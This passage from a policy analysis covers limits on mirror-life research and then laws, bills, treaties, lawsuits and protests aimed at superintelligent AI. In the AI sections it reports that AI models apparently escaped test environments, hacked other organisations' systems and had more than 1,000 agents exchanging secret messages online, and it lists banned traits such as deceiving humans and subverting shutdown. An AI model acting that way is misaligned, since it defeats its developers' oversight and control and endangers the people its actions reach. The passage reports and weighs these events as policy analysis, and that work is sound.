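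Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, did not sign the 2024 article and worries that restrictions would hinder useful chemistry. In *Nature* in September 2025 he argued that a mirror organism is far beyond present science and that a research ban now would be like banning molecular cloning before it had produced insulin. The blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) pairs his argument with one by the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus, who says that people have repeatedly predicted disasters from new biology that never came. That record is a reason for caution about banning whole fields, but it is weaker evidence of safety when a danger could kill everyone, because no one would have survived to record an earlier failure.

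Another complaint is that too few people are taking part. Gillum and colleagues warn that the public may reject rules that experts impose, and they recall that Asilomar excluded most of the people its decisions affected. The mirror life debate has a similar weakness, because people who already oppose mirror life are running much of the process that will recommend what to do about it. Two of the four co-chairs of Carnegie's group, Liu and the former South African politician Wilmot James, signed the 2024 warning. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which some of the signatories founded, provides the group's secretariat and has paid for many of the meetings. Coefficient Giving, which funded Esvelt's early work, also supports the fund. These ties don't make the warning wrong, and the organisers have invited critics to speak.

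### Where to draw the line, and who would enforce it

Few scientists now defend making a mirror organism, and few want to ban mirror molecules. They disagree mainly about mirror versions of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Adamala would stop short of making one, because she thinks a mirror organism would then be fairly easy to create. Zhu expects a mirror ribosome to speed up drug discovery greatly. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but told Ireland he could accept its use outside cells if scientists never put it into a living organism or synthetic cell. His compromise would preserve most of the medical benefit, but it would depend entirely on everyone who had a mirror ribosome choosing not to put it into a cell.

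Participants at the Washington workshop favoured "evidence gates", milestones that would trigger a fresh review before research could continue. This would avoid banning useful work too early. The approach conflicts with RAND's warning that there may be few reliable signs of danger, so reviewers would have to set the milestones well before the creation of a mirror bacterium and be willing to stop the research there.

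American policy does not mention ribosomes and leaves it to judgement whether work on a mirror ribosome needs special review. It requires the review if experts would expect a project to have a real chance of producing a prohibited result, but excludes results that are technically possible and highly unlikely. A university could reasonably argue that a mirror ribosome for making drugs falls outside the rule, and Adamala could reasonably argue that it falls within it.

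No international body could enforce a limit on this research even if scientists agreed on one. RAND researchers have considered using the Biological Weapons Convention to ban mirror cells, but that treaty has no inspectors. Within countries, university biosafety officers would do much of the enforcement, and Gillum and colleagues say these officers often lack resources. The 2024 signatories also suggested monitoring purchases of certain mirror-image materials. This could help oversee private laboratories that funding rules don't cover.

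For now, the high cost of the work makes enforcement easier. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria in less than ten years. Few organisations could spend that much, so a handful of large funders can block most attempts by refusing to pay. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board expects continued progress to lower the cost and let more people try. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported assembling a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness from non-living chemicals. The cell was not alive in the usual sense, but it could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. The same skills could one day make mirror organisms affordable without grant funding.

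## Superintelligent AI: laws, proposed bans and treaties

Several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, whereas hardly anyone still wants to build a mirror bacterium. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The usual argument is that companies train a model by rewarding good results but cannot reliably inspect what aims it has acquired. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. A system with the wrong aims could therefore come into conflict with people and be better at planning than they are. It could also search for survivors in places that offer some protection against a virus, such as remote islands. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself,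 called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Sceptics answer that superintelligent AI does not exist and may never exist. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* describes current AI as a set of powerful tools that do not choose or act independently. That description no longer fits. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sceptics argue more convincingly that escaping from a test is very far from killing everyone. Nobody has demonstrated the steps in between, and people would presumably resist.

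### How compute thresholds work

Most AI laws and bills apply only to large models, and they measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so

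6 × 405,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that California and New York use.

Training compute is a convenient measure for regulators because a company has to plan its hardware before training, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so over time more of the models that a fixed threshold was meant to cover fall below it. Letting a finished model work longer on each problem also makes it more capable without adding to its training compute.

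### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which includes loss of human control among the risks to assess. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the EU has used the Act to request information from more than 30 AI companies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This power to stop sales makes the Act the strongest of the laws now in force. But the Act exempts research and development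 before a model reaches the market, so it gives the Commission little power over a company training a superintelligence in California.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The state cannot order a company to stop, but it can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation if a company breaks its own published plan, which gives a little legal force to any promise in the plan to pause. The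 company may rewrite the plan as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing it that December, and the amended law requires companies to report but does not let the state stop them from releasing a model.

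The US executive order of June 2026 does even less. It created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Conditions on government funding, the main American tool against risky virus research, would not help much either, because private investors pay for most AI development.

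### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

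The bill defines superintelligence in two ways (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The first definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Disempowerment is much broader than extinction, since a system that seized power without killing anyone would qualify.

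The sponsors had narrowed the first definition since their announcement. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day they published the summary, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, AI that is roughly as capable as people. The original wording could arguably have outlawed Astra.

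The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Reason quotes the first, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes several others. They include the ability to

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it;
- get around restrictions and hack into computers;
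- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The sponsors also named subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous ability that the ban would cover. A single such trait would make a system illegal, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy that system, even for use inside a company.

A separate pause would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a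 system to the public. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill's supporters call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk describes this as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company and cancels its charter. For a large developer, that would be a far stronger deterrent than California's $1 million penalty.

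### Traits that models already have

In November 2026 Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the list of traits would outlaw AI that people already use. Its best evidence was the sponsors' press release, reposted as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which says that AI models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. Reason also cited an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research.

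This reading seems correct, and Casar might not dispute much of it. He said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities such as developing biochemical weapons or new AI. The bill also requires the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that the sponsors expected existing systems to have them. But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on possession. Read literally, the ban could make a small business criminally liable for having downloaded a coding model that is good at breaking into computers. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so good intentions might not protect the business. A later version could avoid this by exempting models already in use and forbidding further improvement in the listed abilities.

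Reason also complains that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This complaint is weaker, because a law against causing extinction would be useless if it applied only after the harm was done.

The sponsors' case rests heavily on the incidents of 2026. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders and Casar cite OpenAI's discovery that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems. All three companies had promised to halt or delay development if a model outran their safeguards. The sponsors argue that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise,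 and Casar called the technology "less regulated than the average food truck".

The incidents are good evidence that companies do not fully control their current models. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, which depends on what far more capable systems would do. They are a stronger argument for the pause and the licensing system than for a permanent ban.

### Prospects in the next Congress

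The bill had no cosponsors when Forkast wrote about it, and it will lapse when the session of Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won back both houses in the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Whichever party controls the next Congress, President Trump could veto a ban, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house. He told the UN General Assembly in September that his government would "encourage" superintelligence and not rein it in. He may not have used the word in the bill's sense, because in the same speech he proposed it as a better name for AI in general.

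Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He thought it might win some Republican votes. The bill would target the process that many researchers expect to lead to superintelligence and leave most uses of AI alone, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term once without defining it, and a ban on anything that speeds up AI research could cover an ordinary programming assistant.

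Another bill, S. 2938, would set up a federal programme to test AI systems. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in the Senate in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. The programme would help Congress judge whether superintelligence was likely and would propose responses, including nationalisation, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. Legislators would have better evidence than they have now, but they would still have to agree on a response.

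### The British bill

A bill in Britain's Parliament defines self-improvement more precisely. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, and ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft, does not compare AI with human intelligence. It defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat, evade or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This is closer to the harm people fear, but an inspector could hardly test for it by letting a system take on the army. The bill therefore also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

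1. Resources, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record their customers and report suspicious use.
2. Skills, starting with hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, such as filtering what a model learns from.
3. Accelerants, starting with automated AI research, which the bill would ban outright.

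The draft defines automated research as research in which AI carries out a substantial part of the work and influences its direction, without a person approving the aims and methods before each important stage. An ordinary programming assistant would probably be legal under this test. However, a company could get around the test by having an employee approve every stage without understanding it. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no similar rule for automated research. Casar's skinny bill could borrow the definition and add such a rule.

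The penalties are harsher than the American ones. Developing a superintelligence, deliberately or recklessly, could bring life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The same offence covers work designed to make AI materially better at a precursor skill, and a good purpose is no defence. A researcher who trained a model to break into hospital computers so that the hospitals could fix their security flaws might therefore risk a life sentence.

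Under the bill, inspectors could enter business premises and test a system without the company watching, so that the company could not prepare the system for the test. The home secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the developer had broken no law. None of this would apply to work done wholly abroad, where most of the largest developers are, so the bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial meetings on the subject twice a year.

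Sobel has joined more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules for the most powerful AI, and he wants Britain to raise the issue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. But private members' bills, which individual legislators introduce without the government, rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support this one, though it is considering narrower measures on national security. However, a government spokesman told the House of Lords in February 2026 that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

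### The call of October 2025

Both bills followed a public statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama.

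The halt would end once both conditions were met, so it is closer to a moratorium than to the permanent ban that Sanders proposes. The statement did not specify who would decide when scientists agreed or how to measure public support. Unlike the biologists of 1974, researchers who stopped work on superintelligence would have no date for reconsidering the halt, and a determined minority might be able to block consensus for decades. Supporters could reasonably reply that scientists should agree before anyone risks everyone's life.

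### How a treaty would work, and how a state could cheat

One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

The draft defines what is illegal mainly by the amount of compute used. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Developers could train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they declared the work and let inspectors monitor it. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train more powerful ones. The draft would also ban research that made training much more efficient, because it would defeat the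 limits.

Inspectors would detect violations by tracking the specialised chips that AI needs. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip from 2022) would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it was used. Very few companies can make such chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections would help find the rest. Members would respond to violations with measures such as sanctions, and could use force as a last resort.

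Some arithmetic helps to show what a cheat could get away with. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen of them would take

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 156 million seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned level. The limit on unmonitored chips is therefore well chosen for one small group of them. But a state that hid 1,000 chips would need only 2.5 million seconds, or about a month. Those chips would use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes, which is easy to conceal in an industrial district. The greatest danger may come from chips sold before the treaty, since nobody has a complete record of where they are.

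Better training methods would be still harder to control. If they made each operation three times as productive every year, then after four years a permitted run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as

3^4 × 10^24 ≈ 8 × 10^25

operations today. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot count ideas, and a handful of researchers could work on a new method without any unusual equipment. The nuclear inspectors who missed Iraq's programme before 1991 at least had uranium to look for. The institute concedes that new ways of developing AI could make its treaty less effective, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

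A treaty with these weaknesses could still be useful. The largest projects need huge data centres that are visible to satellites, and developers who had to hide would lose scale, open hiring and outside investment. The treaty would probably be more reliable at delaying superintelligence than at preventing it, and its members would have to keep lowering the limits as methods improved.

### Whether international law already requires action

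Some lawyers argue that, even without a new treaty, a state that lets companies build superintelligence without restraint is already breaking international law. Customary international law has long required states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other states. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called a precautionary approach an "integral part" of that care, so a state could not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse. Human rights law also requires states to protect people's lives from foreseeable threats. These lawyers argue that both duties apply to superintelligence because extinction would be the most serious harm possible and many experts consider it a real possibility.

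The first part of this argument is sound, because the World Court accepted the duty not to damage other states' environment in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. But in the same opinion it found no general ban on those weapons, even though nobody doubted their power to kill. It would therefore be surprising if the law forbade superintelligent AI while experts still dispute its danger.

The precautionary principle is also a weaker legal basis than it appears. Governments adopted it to address environmental damage, and lawyers disagree about whether it binds states that have not accepted it in a treaty. Even where it applies, it requires reasonable measures without specifying which ones. The United States could point to its voluntary testing and to reporting laws in individual US states, and a court would have to explain why those were inadequate.

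In 2010 the World Court held that states must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that might cause significant harm across a border. By analogy, a state might have to assess superintelligence before letting a company build it. This claim is narrower and has better support. The duty would resemble the American environmental law that delayed the release of altered bacteria but could not forbid it.

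Either duty would be difficult to enforce. Neither the United States nor China would normally have to answer a lawsuit at the Court, but the UN General Assembly could ask for another advisory opinion. A favourable opinion would strengthen the case for a treaty, though the nuclear states' response in 1996 suggests that the developers would carry on in the meantime.

### The case against a ban

Opponents can start with the definitions, which differ greatly.

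| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | Compute limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Pause at 10^25 |
| Sobel's bill | Could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading state authorities | None fixed, but suppliers must report |
| S. 2938 | Long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, among other features | Testing above 10^26 |
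| Draft treaty | Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Ban above 10^24 |

Nobody can safely establish that a system meets most of these definitions of superintelligence until it is too late. This is a strong objection to imprisoning people for building something they could not have recognised in advance. It is a weaker objection to limits on compute or automated research, because an inspector can check those while the work is under way.

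A ban would also give up whatever good a superintelligence might do, above all in medicine. Suppose, very generously, that it would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives out of 8 billion, or

60,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.75%.

Under those assumptions, a year's delay saves lives overall if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could accept up to 13 years of delay to eliminate it, while someone who puts it at 0.1% could accept less than two months. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, these periods would be ten times longer. By this calculation, a temporary halt is better than a permanent one for anyone who expects large benefits and counts only people now alive. Anyone who also counts future generations could justify a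 much longer delay.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reaches a similar position without calculations. He accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

His second complaint carries the most weight in Washington. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, adding that the United States was well ahead of China. If nobody can control a superintelligence, he is wrong, because an American one would be as deadly as a Chinese one. If its makers can control it, the first country to have one might gain a decisive advantage. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about whether superintelligence can be controlled. Some people think that control is possible but difficult, and that a careful developer should build superintelligence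 before a careless one does. On that view, a ban in one country would stop some of the careful developers and leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

Casar told Roll Call and other reporters that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to one too. He and Sanders partly accept this objection, since their bill would direct the State Department to seek international agreements, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked for a more modest agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards".

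## Superintelligent AI: lawsuits, protest and public opinion

Legislators have not banned superintelligence, so its opponents have tried to stop the companies by filing lawsuits, blockading an office and appealing to the public. Some of the companies' own researchers have also spoken out. Courts have mostly avoided deciding whether AI could kill everyone. One judge found the harms in a complaint too speculative, and another excluded the topic of extinction from a trial as irrelevant. A jury heard an expert argue that AI was dangerous, but only in the prosecution of a protester for trespass.

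### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, spent two years trying to get AI safety bills through the state legislature. After they failed, he sued OpenAI in May 2025, representing himself. He asked for an injunction to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it showed it had adequate safety measures. In his Scientific American article, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he called this a pause, not a permanent ban. One of his conditions was that OpenAI devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research, a promise he said it had made and abandoned. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president.

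In September 2025, Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* because Hunt lacked standing, so she did not need to decide whether the case raised a political question. The same court had dismissed the lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider in 2008.

A plaintiff seeking an injunction against a future injury has to show that the injury is "certainly impending". Hunt had written that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs, "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and had "the potential" to worsen inequality. The judge italicized these words when she quoted them. She held that each harm depended on a long chain of possibilities, and that the economic and social harms were too general to be concrete.

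She also found that Hunt had not shown how the risks would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. He argued that his expertise and years of campaigning gave him a special stake. That might have helped him in a Hawaii state court, but federal courts require a personal injury, which expertise does not establish.

Judge Otake examined economic, cultural and political injuries. Hunt had quoted industry leaders on the extreme risks of AI, but his own death was not among the injuries she listed. Her decision therefore leaves some room for a plaintiff who says that AI will probably kill him. Such an injury is personal even though everyone would share it, but he would still have to show that it was imminent.

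Hunt's case also failed on redress. Other companies with similar AI systems could go on operating in Hawaii, so Judge Otake did not see how an order against OpenAI alone would remove the danger. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 case in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though American rules could not stop global warming by themselves. Otake answered that Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge. A person to whom Congress has given a procedural right to protect a concrete interest does not have to meet the usual standards for immediacy and redress.

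Congress could require a safety review before a company trains a very powerful model, and let people with a concrete interest sue if the company skips it. The National Environmental Policy Act helped opponents of recombinant DNA research in this way, but Hunt had no such law to use.

The judge let him revise all his claims except one under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which binds the state and not private companies. He filed a new complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI's products. On 9 October 2025 the court told OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). At that point the court had not decided the revised case or placed any restrictions on the company.

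### Extinction as a side issue

Judge Otake quoted an earlier decision from California, *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024). The plaintiffs mainly objected to OpenAI's use of personal data, but their complaint was full of warnings about AI's risks to humanity. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the complaint but allowed them to try again. He accepted that AI might well raise grave concerns for society, but wrote that the plaintiffs were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

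He had a point about that complaint, since the danger to humanity was irrelevant to whether OpenAI had misused anyone's data. The judge in the collider case had also suggested that the debate belonged in politics. But such advice helps only if a legislature is willing to act, and Hunt had gone to court because his legislature was unwilling.

Extinction came up again in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and invested $38 million in it, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of breaking a promise to keep it a non-profit. Musk wanted Altman removed from the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm.

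One of Musk's expert witnesses was Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about advanced AI. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him and called him a "prominent AI doomer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, although Altman had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify but told the lawyers that he could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that he still told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

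Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also raised the subject, saying that "we all could die" because of AI. TechRadar's *‘This is a real risk, we all could die’* quotes the judge as replying that it was ironic for Musk to be building a company "in the exact space" despite these risks. She added that some people did not want to put the future of humanity in Musk's hands either, but "we're not going to get into that business".

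On 18 May, after less than two hours of discussion, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether Altman had broken a promise. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers was right to keep the question of extinction out of the trial, because a founder can break a promise about a charity whether or not its product is dangerous. The trial would also have been a poor test of the danger, because Musk wanted to change who ran OpenAI and how it was organised, and his own company was competing to build the same technology. The trial may have affected OpenAI's reputation more than its work. Several witnesses questioned Altman's honesty, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly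 court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes the company as still on course for one of the largest share offerings in history.

### State courts and attorneys general

Since the summer of 2026, most of the important cases have been in state courts, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. Several plaintiffs are state attorneys general, who can sue to protect the public without showing personal harm.

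Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and of harming children, partly by guiding them towards self-harm. On 28 September he asked a court in Highlands County to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight (WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026)). In October eight more states sued in their own courts. They want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. California's attorney general sued in November, accusing the company of making deceptive claims about safety and of developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*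 (2026)).

These states avoid the problem of imminence by alleging injuries that have already happened to real people, and they ask for an order that would also limit future models. However, an injunction is supposed to fit the harm. Evidence that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to hurt himself is a good reason to change how it talks to teenagers, but a much less obvious reason to forbid AI that improves itself. The states will need separate evidence for that part of the order.

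On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The danger to humanity is central to their case. They argue in their complaint, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, that no other industry is allowed to treat the development of products that "could kill us all" as inevitable. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, meaning unreasonable interference with the community's health or comfort.

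The non-profits' case is better designed than Hunt's. They are suing the leading American developers together, which partly answers the objection that if only one company were stopped, the others would carry on, though developers abroad still could. They also quote the defendants. CERN always denied that its collider was dangerous, whereas Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have said publicly that AI might destroy civilisation. Such statements make it difficult for a company to call the fear absurd, but they do not show that the harm is close, and Hunt lost even though he had quoted similar ones.

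California also limits standing, since a private plaintiff can sue under its unfair practices law only after losing money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to spend resources to counter the practice, so the non-profits may qualify. They would still have to persuade a judge that developing a powerful model is unlawful or unfair, even though no statute forbids it.

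Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A lawsuit can influence a company before any judge rules, but the timing alone does not show that Florida's request caused the pause.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI, a small protest group based near San Francisco, wants a permanent worldwide ban because its members think AI will probably cause human extinction. On 22 February 2025 some of them chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The police said they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused, and someone cut the chain, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher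 in her late sixties, became the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco.

Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse. In California the defendant has to prove that all of the following are more likely than not:

- she acted in an emergency, to prevent significant harm to someone;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
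- her act did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to prevent;
- she believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

Kaufmyn's lawyer subpoenaed Sam Altman to support the defence. Kaufmyn cited his remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". The court cancelled the subpoena in December 2025, though she hoped to have it reissued, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

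Russell testified for Kaufmyn and argued that companies should have to give rigorous safety guarantees before they continue developing more capable AI. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that in June 2026 the jury rejected Kaufmyn's necessity argument and found her guilty. This implies that Judge Michael Begert let the jurors consider necessity in some form, although the district attorney's announcement of the verdict does not mention any ruling on it.

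A juror could have taken the danger seriously and still convicted her, because chaining one door for a short time was unlikely to prevent extinction and she had legal ways to protest, including one the police offered her at the scene. The emergency requirement also raises the problem Hunt faced in his civil case, because the disaster she feared was years away and disputed.

The jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Judge Begert then dismissed the first of these because of concerns about free speech. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect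 with Rafael Mandelman*. She went to jail on 14 August.

The protests have had no visible effect on the companies. Another activist, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in 2025 and ended it after 30 days without a reply from Amodei. Only one news outlet answered the emailed invitation to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. The group's reputation also suffered in December 2025, when police warned that a member who had disappeared might be a violent threat to OpenAI. Kaufmyn now wants to focus on San Francisco's elected officials, saying "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

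### What the polls asked

Stop AI attracts few people, but many share its worry. In September 2026 a Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared this poll with four other surveys and reported the result in the title of its article, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly.

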